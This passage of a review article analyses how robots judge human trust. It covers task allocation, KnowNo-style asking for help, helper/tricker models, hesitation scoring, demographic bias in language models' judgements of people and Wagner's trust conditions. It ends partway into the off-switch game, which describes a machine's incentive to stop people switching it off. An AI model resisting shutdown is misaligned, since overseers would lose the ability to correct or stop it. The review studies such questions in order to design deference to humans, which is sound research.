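| Correct capabilities | Tsarouchi and colleagues | 79% | 38% |
| Nothing | Random | 66% | 10% |
| Nothing at first, then learns | Trust-based | 77% | 41% |
| Capabilities 0.1 too high | Tsarouchi and colleagues | 79% | 38% |

The trust-based method clearly does better than random assignment, but its advantage over the 2017 method depends on how discarded tasks are scored. Ali and colleagues counted each discarded task as a failure by either the human or the robot, chosen at random, and charged the team that party's cost even though nobody had attempted the task. The trust-based method gave most of these tasks, which neither party was likely to complete, to the cheaper robot. If discarding a task had been free, the 2017 method would probably have earned more than the trust-based method when it had the correct capabilities.

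Later work uses trust to assign tasks in larger teams. *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) compared four trust models with a method that ignores trust. It found that trust-based assignment generally worked better in teams of ten humans and ten robots than in smaller ones.

### Robots that ask when they are unsure

A real robot can only estimate its own capabilities, and if it overestimates them, it will override people who are right. One safeguard is for the robot to ask for help when it is unsure of its own plan. The grocery robot in the study by Mangalindan and colleagues instead asked for help when it expected its supervisor to interrupt.

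The best-known method is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed for robots that plan with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo then works in four steps:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
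2. The language model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers that contain the correct one at a guaranteed rate. The designers first collect practice scenarios with known correct answers. For each scenario, they calculate an error score: 1 minus the probability the language model assigned to the correct option.

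With 19 practice scenarios and a target of 85%, the method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 17th, because (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. A new scenario's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among the practice scores, so the chance that it is no higher than the 17th is at least 17/20, or 85%. The 85% minimum still holds if the language model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then has to keep more options and ask for help more often.

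In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. The robot completed 74% of the trials, against a target of 75%, but asked for help in 92% of them. When it never asked for help, it completed 38%. A simpler method, which added options until their total probability passed a set level, completed 72% and asked for help in every trial.

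The guarantee covers the robot's choice of plan but not its movements. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks.

### Successors of KnowNo

KnowNo became a standard baseline. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, tests it alongside other methods. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed error score with a learned one that adapts to the situation.

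Other successors distinguish between reasons for being unsure. A robot might not know which bowl the person means, or it might know but be unable to pick it up. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, handle both. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and describes the results in words. A model that handles both images and text then assigns probabilities to the different results and to "none of the above". The robot responds to the set that remains after conformal prediction:

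| Options that remain | Response |
|---|---|
| One result | carry out the movement |
| Two or more | ask the person what they meant |
| Only "none of the above" | ask the person to correct the movement by hand, and learn from it |

Yuan and colleagues found that the model was too confident when every sampled movement had the same result. If someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sampled movements put it in the right-hand hole, the model strongly favours that hole and doesn't account for the possibility that the person is left-handed. To reduce this error, the researchers have the model list what the person might mean before it judges the movements.

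On ambiguous instructions, clarifying questions raised the success rate by a further 15% over a version that did not calibrate its confidence. Each condition had 20 trials, so the difference is only a few trials. In a task with a cup, human help took up 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when people watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several versions of its control program disagreed.

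Other recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) notes that a robot can appear confident for most of a failed attempt and show only a brief burst of uncertainty just before things go wrong. Averaging over the whole attempt hides this burst, so the method uses the highest uncertainty in any short window. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes slightly altered copies of the model and measures how much their movements differ. *CalVLA* (2026) trains the model's confidence on whether its attempts succeed.

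### What happens when the helper is wrong

KnowNo's guarantee depends on the person giving the right answer. That assumption is reasonable when the robot asks which bowl the person wants, because nobody else knows better. At the junction, the robot would ask where the survivor is, and the operator may not know.

Suppose the robot's map gives the left passage a probability of 0.7 and the right passage 0.3. Both exceed the threshold of 0.2, so the robot asks the operator and follows the answer. The correct passage is always among the options, so conformal prediction has worked as intended. But the operator is right only 60% of the time, so the robot finds the survivor less often than if it had followed its map, which would succeed 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires faithful help, and suggest including human error in future versions. Yuan and colleagues'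 robot also treats the person's answer as the new instruction.

How the robot asks may also affect the answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers still understand little about how people use such sets of options. An operator who sees only the two passages on the robot's map might not mention a third way in.

### When the robot is confident and wrong

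A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure will not ask when it is confident but wrong. In the experiment by Chiou and colleagues, a box was missing from the robot's map. A planner using that map could assign high confidence to a route through the box, and altered copies of the planner might all agree on that route if they used the same map.

Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, because it guarantees only an average success rate over scenarios like the practice ones. A success rate of 85% could mean 92.5% in the easiest four-fifths of scenarios and 55% in the rest. The robot probably disagrees with a competent operator more often in the hard scenarios, where its confidence is least reliable. A building that has just collapsed may also be unlike any of the practice scenarios.

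Recent measurements suggest that confidence is a weak guide even in ordinary conditions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested AI models that place pieces with the help of a human partner. The models were more likely to ask a question when they were more uncertain, but when they acted, their uncertainty did little to distinguish wrong placements from correct ones. Flagging every placement with above-median uncertainty would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but also 41% to 48% of the correct ones.

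The robot should therefore treat an operator's objection as evidence, even when the robot is confident and has not asked for input. However, *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) notes that recovery methods mainly rely on the robot to detect its own failure and ask for help, and that few let the person start the correction.

### Disagreements after a task has begun

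Ali and colleagues' method assigns each task as a whole before anyone starts it. If the robot is assigned to choose the passage and the operator then says "go right", the method doesn't cover what the robot should do. The researchers leave such disagreements, including how humans and robots might negotiate over tasks, to future work.

A profile can still help if the robot finds out why the operator objects. If the operator is relying on memory of the building, the relevant task is choosing a passage, for which trust is 0.44 in the example above. If the operator saw a hand move in the camera feed, the relevant task is closer to spotting the hazard sign. Trust for that task was 1 before the wrong route, and would have stayed at 1 if the robot had attributed the error only to the operator's knowledge of the building.

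Profiles also account for some of the mistakes that humans and robots share. Suppose a human and a robot are each right 90% of the time at easy junctions and 50% of the time at hard ones, and that half the junctions are hard. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If their errors are independent at each kind of junction, both are wrong 13% of the time, more than the 9% obtained by multiplying their overall error rates. A robot that recognises a hard junction can use the 50% figure for both itself and the human. It still needs another way to detect errors with a common cause, such as those that occur when the operator is reading the robot's faulty map.

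### Supporting each other instead of choosing

In *The Role of Interdependence in Trust* (2021), Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw argue that trust in a team depends on how its members rely on and support one another during the work. They object to treating the problem as a choice between human and robot. Someone who can't do a task alone may still be able to help a partner do it better, and comparing their capabilities separately leaves this out.

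At the junction, the robot could stop, point its camera down the right-hand passage and ask the operator what they saw. The operator could mark a blocked doorway on the map and let the robot plan again. If each error has a loss of 1, the better choice in the original disagreement still has an expected loss of 0.39. A closer look that settled the question would be worthwhile if the delay and any other losses it caused came to less than 0.39.

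This is a strong objection to any method that only assigns whole tasks, and it adds an option missing from the comparison of left and right. But it doesn't remove the need to choose, because the radio link may fail, the second look may be inconclusive, or the survivor may not have time for one. If the operator marks a doorway as blocked, the robot still has to decide whether to believe it.

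## Judging whether a person's information can be believed

If an operator marks a doorway as blocked, the robot can treat the mark as a report that may be true or false. Several models treat people as informants whose statements the robot has to either check or believe. Depending on the model, the evidence may be the person's past reports, the way the person speaks, or just a written description of the person.

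### Helpers and trickers

One line of work began with an experiment on children reported in *The Development of Distrust* (Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman, 2011). Ninety children aged three to five watched an adult advise someone who was looking for a sticker in one of two boxes. Some adults, the helpers, pointed to the right box, and others, the trickers, pointed to the wrong one. The same adult then advised the child. Three-year-olds tended to accept everyone's advice, and only the five-year-olds told helpers from trickers. Psychologists link this skill to theory of mind, the ability to recognise that other people have beliefs and intentions different from one's own.

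In 2016, Massimiliano Patacchiola and Angelo Cangelosi turned the experiment into a Bayesian network, the kind of model that OPTIMo uses to estimate a supervisor's trust. Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, extended it and ran it on Pepper, a humanoid robot. The network has four variables, each of which can be "left" or "right":

- where the person believes the sticker is
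- where the person points, which depends on that belief
- where the robot believes the sticker is
- where the robot looks, which depends on its own belief and on where the person points

The robot recognises people by their faces and keeps a separate network for each. In six practice rounds, the person puts a sticker on one of two marked places on a table and gives a hint. The robot follows every hint, checks with its camera whether the sticker is there, and turns the counts into probabilities. In later rounds, it starts with no information about where the sticker is, hears a hint, and looks in the place with the higher probability.

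| Person | Probability of looking where the person points, "mature" robot | Same, "immature" robot |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Tricker | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The mature robot follows the helper's hints and looks in the opposite place when the tricker points. The immature robot follows hints from both, as the youngest children did. After a wrong hint, the mature robot records that the person knew where the sticker was and pointed elsewhere, while the immature one records that the person believed the hint. The researchers set this rule by hand, so neither robot developed a theory of mind through experience.

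The 0.65 is an average over two cases, the sticker being on the left or on the right, and not the probability that a helper's hint is correct. The published values fit a simple count with one imaginary observation added for each possible outcome. During practice, a helper pointed left three times and the sticker was there each time, which gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 for the first case. The robot never saw a helper point left when the sticker was on the right, so the imaginary observations alone give 0.5 for the second. Because the robot doesn't know where the sticker is, the two values are averaged to 0.65. A search robot that compared this with the 0.70 for its own map would override a helper who had never been wrong. Even an endless perfect record would raise the average only to 0.75.

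The person's belief also has no effect on the robot's choice once the person has pointed, because that choice then depends only on where they pointed and what the robot itself believes. A simple count of right and wrong hints would therefore separate helpers from trickers just as well. The belief variable is useful for predicting what someone will do. When the mature robot could see the sticker, it gave a probability of 0.57 that the tricker also knew where it was, and 0.62 that the tricker would point to the wrong place.

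Patacchiola and Cangelosi (2022), in *A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind*, built a more ambitious system called Thrive for the iCub, another humanoid robot. It learns by trial and error, and a Bayesian network supplies an internal measure of cost, so the robot can start learning without an outside reward. The robot reproduced two psychological experiments, and its results were in line with the human data. This is good evidence for a model of how children learn whom to trust, but it doesn't show whether a robot makes better decisions with such a model. A tally would be the natural comparison for testing that.

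### How the robot judges a stranger

A robot that has never met an operator has no network for them. Vinanzi and colleagues have it build one from memories of other people, and they wanted those memories to behave like human ones, with betrayals harder to forget than ordinary events. Each remembered hint gets an importance value:

importance = |information in this hint − average information in that person's hints| / (age of the memory + 1)

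Rarer events contain more information, which is measured in bits. The robot discards hints with an importance of 0.005 or less. It keeps one copy of each hint with an importance up to 0.3, two copies up to 0.6, and three above that. It then draws five hints from this collection, with more important hints more likely to be drawn, and adds a mirror image of each so that neither side of the table is favoured.

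Suppose someone gave nine correct hints and one wrong one, all four time steps ago. If we ignore which side the sticker was on, the wrong hint contains 3.32 bits, each correct one contains 0.15, and the average is 0.47. The importance of the wrong hint is 2.85/5 = 0.57, so the robot keeps two copies of it. The importance of each correct hint is about 0.06, so the robot keeps one copy of each. This raises the share of wrong hints in memory from 10% to 18%. The distortion later gets much worse, because the robot forgets all nine correct hints after about 63 time steps but keeps the wrong one for about 570. Between those times, the robot remembers only the person's one mistake, and it uses that memory to judge strangers.

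In simulations, Vinanzi and colleagues exposed the robot to groups of eight people, ranging from all helpers to all trickers. The robot tended to trust the next person if it had mostly met helpers and distrust them if it had mostly met trickers. The researchers compare this with a stage of infancy described by the psychologist Erik Erikson, in which the quality of care a child receives shapes its willingness to trust. For a search robot, past operators are a reasonable guide to a new one if they had similar training and worked in similar buildings. The robot should give each of their hints equal weight, because a surprising mistake is no more informative about the next operator than an unsurprising one.

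### The honest person who doesn't know

Vinanzi and colleagues state that estimating a person's belief lets the robot tell trickery from honest error. The mature robot cannot make this distinction, because its training rule records every wrong hint as a lie. That does no harm in the sticker task, where the person places the sticker and so always knows where it is. An operator outside a damaged building, however, may not know where the survivor is and may point the wrong way in good faith.

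In a simple model with two types of people, helpers give correct hints 90% of the time and trickers 10% of the time. The robot starts with even odds that a person is a helper. A correct hint multiplies those odds by 9, because a helper is nine times as likely to give one, and a wrong hint divides them by 9. After two correct hints and one wrong one, the odds are 9 × 9 / 9 = 9 to 1, a 90% belief that the person is a helper. The chance that their next hint is right is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

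In this model, the robot's belief depends only on how many more correct hints than wrong ones a person has given. The robot would also be 90% sure that someone with 51 correct hints and 50 wrong ones was a helper, although that person is obviously guessing. The next table adds a third type, an honest guesser who is right half the time, and assumes that the robot initially considers all three types equally likely.

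| Hints so far | Belief in a helper, two types | Chance next hint is right, two types | Belief in a helper, three types | Chance next hint is right, three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 correct | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 2 correct | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Adding the third type changes what the robot does at the junction. If both errors are equally bad and the robot's map is right 70% of the time, the two-type robot follows the operator, because it calculates a 0.82 probability that the operator's report is correct. The three-type robot calculates only 0.63, so it follows its map. By then it assigns a probability of 0.58 to the operator being a guesser.

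The robot should also respond differently to ignorance and deceit. With two passages, a tricker who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as a helper, because the robot can do the opposite of what they say. A guesser's hint is useless whether the robot follows it or does the opposite. A clearer camera picture might turn a guesser into a helper, but it wouldn't make a tricker honest. Of the three grounds of trust, the guesser lacks ability and the tricker lacks benevolence or integrity. The robot can't tell them apart by counting errors; it needs to know what the person could see. If the operator's video link was down when they gave the wrong direction, ignorance is the better explanation.

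Even assuming a fixed error rate underestimates how hard trickers can be to catch. Those in the experiment were always wrong, which makes them easy to identify, but a person who wanted to mislead a robot would give it correct directions until a wrong one mattered.

### Scoring hesitation

A robot that asks a passer-by for directions usually has no record of that person's earlier advice. In *Can a Robot Trust You?*, Dorbala, Srinivasan and Bera (2020) therefore have the robot judge whether to believe the person by how they sound. Their robot looks for a place such as a kitchen in a building it doesn't know, and it can ask the people it meets for directions. It converts their answers into a list of turns, so "Go straight and take the second left" becomes straight, straight, left. To develop this step, the researchers collected more than 200 instructions from people looking at a floor plan.

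Each direction starts with a confidence score of 1. The program multiplies the score by a fixed number when it detects one of three signs of doubt:

- 0.5 for a hesitation, such as "err"
- 0.75 for a self-correction, such as "take a right, I mean a left"
- 0.5 for uncertain words, such as "probably" or "I think"

A direction with all three signs scores 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.19. The whole answer's score is the average of its directions' scores. If someone fluently says to go straight but hesitates and corrects themselves about the next turn, the two directions score 1 and 0.375, so the answer scores about 0.69.

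A second part of the system sets how sceptical the robot is. Dorbala and colleagues expected a gullible robot to do well in an office, where most people know the layout, and a sceptical one to do better in a crowded shopping mall. They trained this part with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Whenever the robot meets a person or reaches a junction, the network receives the latest directions, their confidence scores, and the numbers of junctions passed and people asked. It outputs an action (turn, go straight, go back or ask) and one of ten trust values between 0 and 1.

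The rewards took several attempts to get right. In the first version, the robot learned only to ask people for directions. When the researchers added a penalty for asking when nobody was there, it asked at the right times but ignored the answers. They then rewarded it for doing what it was told, and it followed everyone's directions. The final version adds a reward that grows as the robot's trust value gets closer to the speaker's confidence score.

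Because of that last reward, the trust value measures how confident people sound. The robot also earns rewards for reaching its goal and for passing few junctions, but those rewards don't depend on the trust value. If everyone in the building gave fluent but wrong directions, the robot would earn the most by setting its trust value close to 1 whenever it followed them.

The paper also describes the trust value in two opposite ways. In the main text, a robot with a low value is sceptical and keeps asking new people, but in the caption to the system diagram, it is gullible and accepts every direction. The first description fits a value that measures how much the robot trusts, and the second fits a threshold that the speaker's confidence has to reach. A designer would need to know which meaning is correct before using the value to control a robot.

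### What the tests show

Dorbala and colleagues trained the network in a simulated set of corridors with people walking up and down. Each simulated person has a mental map and gives directions along a route through it. Some have the wrong destination in mind, a place next to the real one. The program sets their confidence with a bell-shaped curve centred on the goal:

confidence = 1/(2πσ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

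Here d is the distance between the person and the goal, and σ sets how quickly confidence falls as d grows. Confidence is 61% of its value at the goal when the person is σ away, and 14% when the person is 2σ away.

The simulation therefore can't test whether hesitation is a sign of bad directions. The paper doesn't specify whether people further from the goal are also more likely to have the wrong destination in mind. If they are, confidence predicts accuracy because the programmers made both depend on distance. If they aren't, a person's confidence may reveal little about whether their directions are right, and detecting it would help the network little. Longer routes do offer more chances for a wrong turn, which could also link confidence to accuracy, but that link would come from the simulated corridors. In a real building, a caretaker far from the kitchen may know the way there better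 than a visitor who is close to it.

During 10,000 training steps, the total reward rose to about 5,000, far more than a robot acting at random earned. The trust value settled at around 0.5, which the researchers interpret as the average confidence of the simulated people, while the random robot's value never settled. These results show that the network learned to earn the rewards. However, a random robot is a very weak baseline, and the total includes rewards for following people and for matching their confidence. A more useful test would compare the trained robot with one that follows directions but ignores hesitation, and measure how often and how quickly each reaches the goal.

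The researchers also ran two experiments with a real robot in their laboratory, comparing its sceptical and gullible versions in each. They asked people to give trustworthy directions in one experiment and untrustworthy directions in the other. The paper reports no success rates, travel times or numbers of participants for these tests. Because the speakers were told how reliable to be, the experiments could at most show how the robot responds to the signs of doubt it was built to detect, not whether people who don't know the way produce those signs.

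Dorbala and colleagues acknowledge that noisy audio can lead to a wrong trust score, and plan to also use gestures and the way people walk. Better detection would make the confidence score more accurate, but it would still not show whether confident people are more likely to be correct.

### A hesitant speaker who is right

Two operators might give a robot different directions at the junction. The first has just seen a hand move on a poor camera picture and says, "Err, I think it's right, no, left," which is correct. The second is reading last year's floor plan and says, without a pause, "Take the right-hand passage." The first scores 0.19 and the second scores 1, so a robot that chose between them by score would go the wrong way.

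Reading the score as a probability makes things worse because, with only two passages, a 19% chance that the survivor is on the left means an 81% chance that they are on the right. The robot would treat an honest, hesitant operator as a tricker and do the opposite of what they advised. Hesitation alone can justify ignoring someone's advice, but reversing it requires much stronger evidence.

Hesitation may still be evidence that a direction is wrong, and the robot could learn how strong that evidence is from a record of spoken directions and their outcomes. Suppose an operator is right 60% of the time, and hesitates in 30% of correct directions and 45% of wrong ones. When they hesitate, the chance that they are right is 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.45), or 50%. When they don't, it is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.22), or about 66%. The fixed multiplier of 0.5 would have lowered the estimate for a hesitant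 direction from 60% to 30%, instead of to 50%.

These rates would vary from person to person. Someone who stammers or is speaking a second language may hesitate just as often when right as when wrong, and so may an operator who is short of sleep, as those at the World Trade Center were. A robot with fixed multipliers would mark down everything these people said, so its score could depend on who was speaking rather than on what they knew.

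### Language models as judges of people

The same problem is easier to measure in large language models, which can judge a person from a short description. Some robots already use such models for planning, as KnowNo does. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) asked five models to make decisions about imaginary people: how to rate a senior manager, how much to lend a friend starting a business, how much to donate to a friend's charity, how many days to travel with a trip guide, and how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter.

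Each description presented the person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and gave their gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which made 144 combinations per scenario. The researchers ran each description 12 times with each model in each scenario, or 43,200 simulations in total. After making its decision, the model also rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity in a questionnaire. About 1,000 human participants each answered the same questions about one person.

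Both the models and the humans gave higher ratings to people described as high in a quality than to those described as low in it, but the difference was larger for the models. On a five-point scale, the models rated a manager described as competent an average of 3.58 points higher for competence than one described as incompetent, while humans rated the competent manager 1.57 points higher. The models' decisions were also more predictable. In the babysitter scenario, the three qualities and the demographic details explained between 56% and 84% of the variation in the models' answers and 21% in the humans'. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because about 200 different people answered each scenario, while each model answered the same question repeatedly.

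Humans who rated a person highly on competence, benevolence or integrity tended to rate that person highly on the other two as well, and the link was strongest between benevolence and integrity. The models' ratings of the three qualities were less closely linked. Benevolence sometimes counted against borrowers. When competence and integrity were equal, GPT-5 lent about $1,900 less for each extra point of benevolence, and the human participants lent about $7,500 less.

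The demographic effects were largest when money was involved. The table shows how much each detail changed the average loan, in thousands of dollars, after allowing for the three qualities. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Borrower | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male instead of female | +5.4 | +2.7 | +7.3 | +1.9 | +7.7 | (−4.3) |
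| Aged 60 instead of 20 | +23.2 | +16.6 | +34.7 | +10.8 | +14.5 | (−4.2) |
| Jewish instead of Christian | (+3.0) | +1.7 | +13.9 | +2.6 | +13.1 | (+4.5) |
| Muslim instead of Christian | −6.2 | −5.0 | (−0.6) | (−0.3) | (+0.9) | (+3.7) |

One extra point of competence raised GPT-5's estimate by about $16,500. Being 60 instead of 20 therefore raised it as much as 1.4 extra points of competence did, and being male as much as a third of a point. Age could be a weak sign of business experience that the description left out, but religion is much harder to justify this way. The study can't rule out such biases in people, because with about 200 participants it could easily have missed effects of several thousand dollars.

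In the donation scenario, all five models gave more to a 60-year-old than to a 20-year-old, by about $100 to $1,700. The models showed little bias about managers or babysitters. Most also showed little about trip guides, but Gemini 2 Flash recommended 18 fewer days with a 60-year-old guide than with a 20-year-old one, and 12 fewer with a man than with a woman. In *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), Hebrew University's announcement of the study's publication in a Royal Society journal, Lerman warns that two systems can look similar and still judge people very differently.

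Language models also differ in how trustworthy they predict strangers will be. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested 20 models with the Trust Game. In this game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. Each model was given five past rounds and predicted what share the next player would return. The researchers used the prediction to simulate five new rounds and repeated this 30 times, until the predictions reflected the model's prior assumptions more than the initial examples.

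Human players return an average of 37% of the money they receive. GPT-4.1's estimates were the closest to the human results, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast gave lower estimates. Small differences matter because a player profits from sending money only if the other player returns more than a third. When Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of different kinds of players, they could predict its estimates well from stereotypes about how warm and competent such people are.

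### From imaginary borrowers to real operators

Neither study involved a robot. The models judged people from descriptions alone, and in the loan scenario nobody could check whether the borrower would have repaid. The results therefore don't show that a search robot would override a younger operator or a Muslim one. Several of the models are also old by 2026 standards, and their successors may have different biases. If a robot's score for its operator depends only on the outcomes of past instructions, the operator's religion can't directly affect it.

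A robot that plans with a language model is more exposed to bias, because its instructions might include the operator's name and job title, and a camera or microphone can reveal age and gender. Any bias would matter most at the start, when the robot has little other evidence about the operator. In the Bayesian formula that Biswas and colleagues used, a starting estimate that counts as much as four observed answers loses half its influence after four checked instructions and nine-tenths after 36, which may be more than the robot can check in an emergency. If the model began by rating one operator 10 points lower than an equally good one, the gap would still be 5 points after four instructions. That is enough to make the robot choose a map that is right 70% of the time over an operator who is right 72% of the time.

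Designers can reduce the risk by withholding personal details from the language model and calculating the operator's score separately, from outcomes. They can also test for bias as Lerman and Dover did, by giving the robot the same disputed instruction many times, changing only the operator's age, gender or religion, and counting how often it defers. A difference would be clear evidence of bias, because nothing relevant to the choice of passage would have changed.

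The danger is greater for robots that judge members of the public. The 2026 review by Vinanzi and colleagues suggests that security robots in shops could use estimates of trust to identify suspicious behaviour. Shoppers give the robot no directions to check, so they cannot correct a bad first impression as an operator eventually can by giving accurate directions about the passages.

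## Payoff matrices and mathematical models of obedience

Most trust models leave out the consequences of mistakes or include them only implicitly in a threshold. Two groups of researchers modeled these consequences explicitly. Alan Wagner and colleagues worked out when a situation calls for trust, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out when a robot should let a human stop it or give it orders.

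### When a situation demands trust

*Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) defines trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee will act in a way that reduces the trustor's risk, when the trustor has put something at stake. Mayer and colleagues had defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable. A belief is easier to program than a willingness because a robot can store a belief as a probability.

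Wagner and Arkin describe each situation with an outcome matrix, a table of what each party gains or loses for every combination of actions. One of their examples is the trust fall, an exercise in which one person leans back and another is supposed to catch them. These are the trustor's outcomes:

| Trustor's action | Trustee catches | Trustee does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Lean back | 6 | −6 |
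| Stay upright | 0 | 0 |

They list five conditions for trust. The first four concern the situation, and a program can check them one by one:

1. The trustee does not act before the trustor.
2. If the trustor takes the trusting action, the outcome depends on what the trustee does. Here the difference is 12, which has to exceed a set minimum.
3. If the trustor takes the other action, the outcome hardly depends on the trustee. Here the difference is 0.
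4. The trustor gains most if the trustee honours the trust, less by not trusting, and least if the trustee breaks the trust. Here 6 > 0 > −6.
5. The trustor believes that the trustee is likely enough to honour the trust.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each cooperate or betray, does not meet the conditions for a situation that demands trust. In Wagner and Arkin's version, a player who cooperates gets 8 or 0, depending on the other player, and one who betrays gets 12 or 4. The third condition fails because the payoff of either choice depends on the other player. Wagner and Arkin suggest that raising the 8 to 9 and adjusting the cut-offs would make the game demand trust. But the fourth condition would still fail, because a player would get 12 for betraying a cooperative partner and only 9 for cooperating.

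A robot that must take one of two passages also has no safe choice, since the result of each depends on whether the operator is right. The conditions apply only if the robot can instead stop and wait without losing much.

In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) add a formula for the trustor's risk, which is the loss from a breach of trust multiplied by the probability of a breach. In the trust fall, where the loss is 12, a partner who fails to catch one person in ten creates a risk of 12 × 0.1 = 1.2. The trustor compares this risk with a personal limit, which Wagner and colleagues attribute to history and personality.

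For a robot that maximises its average outcome, the payoff matrix determines how much risk to accept. Leaning back is worth 6 minus the risk, and staying upright is worth 0, so the robot should lean back whenever the risk is below 6. If there is broken glass on the floor and a fall is worth −60 instead of −6, the risk with the same partner is 66 × 0.1 = 6.6, and the robot should stay upright even though its estimate of the partner's reliability hasn't changed.

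### What people count as trust

In *Towards Robots that Trust*, Wagner and Robinette (2015) tested whether people agree with the conditions by having 128 online participants each read 12 short stories and judge whether a character's decision showed trust. The stories concerned an investment, directions or a hiring decision, and stated the outcome for every combination of actions. In pilot studies, words such as "invest" and "hire" had led some people to see trust whatever the outcomes were, so the final stories used "perform an action" instead.

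| Kind of story | Answers that agreed with the conditions |
|---|---|
| Meets the conditions | 93% |
| All outcomes are equal | 83% |
| Only the trustor's choice matters, and the trusting action pays more | 78% |
| Only the trustor's choice matters, and the other action pays more | 63% |
| Only the trustee's choice matters, and breaking trust pays the trustor more | 70% |
| Only the trustee's choice matters, and honouring trust pays the trustor more | 36% |
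| The trusting action pays more if the trustee breaks the trust | 62% |

Across all 1,536 answers, the correlation between the conditions and people's judgements was 0.59. Agreement was lowest for stories in which the trustor had no meaningful choice and did best if the trustee honoured the trust. Most answers described the decision in these stories as trust, but under the conditions a decision counts as trust only if the trustor could have avoided the risk. This narrower meaning suits a robot deciding whether to rely on someone, because a robot with no alternative has no decision to make.

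In a second experiment, 120 people had to get out of a simulated maze and could choose to follow a robot guide. For some, the exit was in plain sight, so using the robot carried no risk. Among the 50 who chose the robot in a maze with a hidden exit, 74% said they trusted it, compared with 33% of the other 70. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the situation, because the 70 include 28 people who turned the robot down. At most 55% of the people who used the robot with the exit in sight reported trusting it, assuming none of those 28 did. The situation still seems to matter, but by perhaps 20 percentage points instead of 41.

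Later experiments supported the risk formula only in part. Wagner and colleagues report that after a robot had guided people badly through a simulated maze, the number willing to follow it again fell by 30% when a cash bonus was at stake and by 50% when their simulated character's survival was at stake. But in a real building with artificial smoke in the hallway, 27 of 29 people followed or stood by a robot that had already made navigation mistakes, contrary to the formula's prediction. Many of them had not noticed the emergency exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice.

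Wagner and colleagues also describe a test in which a small humanoid robot called NAO was the trustor. It played the investor in a game like the Trust Game that Yan and colleagues gave to language models, investing up to four chips per round. Some partners returned everything in the sixth round as a sign of trust. When the robot used the conditions to recognise this sign, it raised its investment, and both sides then earned 6 chips per round. Without the conditions, it did not recognise the sign and ended up with 4 chips per round, while its partner got 2. All ten partners were the experimenter in different costumes, following a script, so the test shows that the program works as designed but does not show whether it can judge real people.

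Wagner's use of game theory was unusual in robotics. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, point out that game theorists and robotics researchers had developed separate theories of trust for over thirty years. Robotics researchers had studied what trust consists of and what causes it, and game theorists had studied single decisions to trust. Razin and Feigh try to connect the two with their trust index.

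### The off-switch game

The Berkeley group began with the AI safety worry that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot has a possible action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

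Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The human knows which value applies, but makes the wrong decision with probability e.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who is never wrong | 10 | 0 | 8 |
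| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 8 − 10e |

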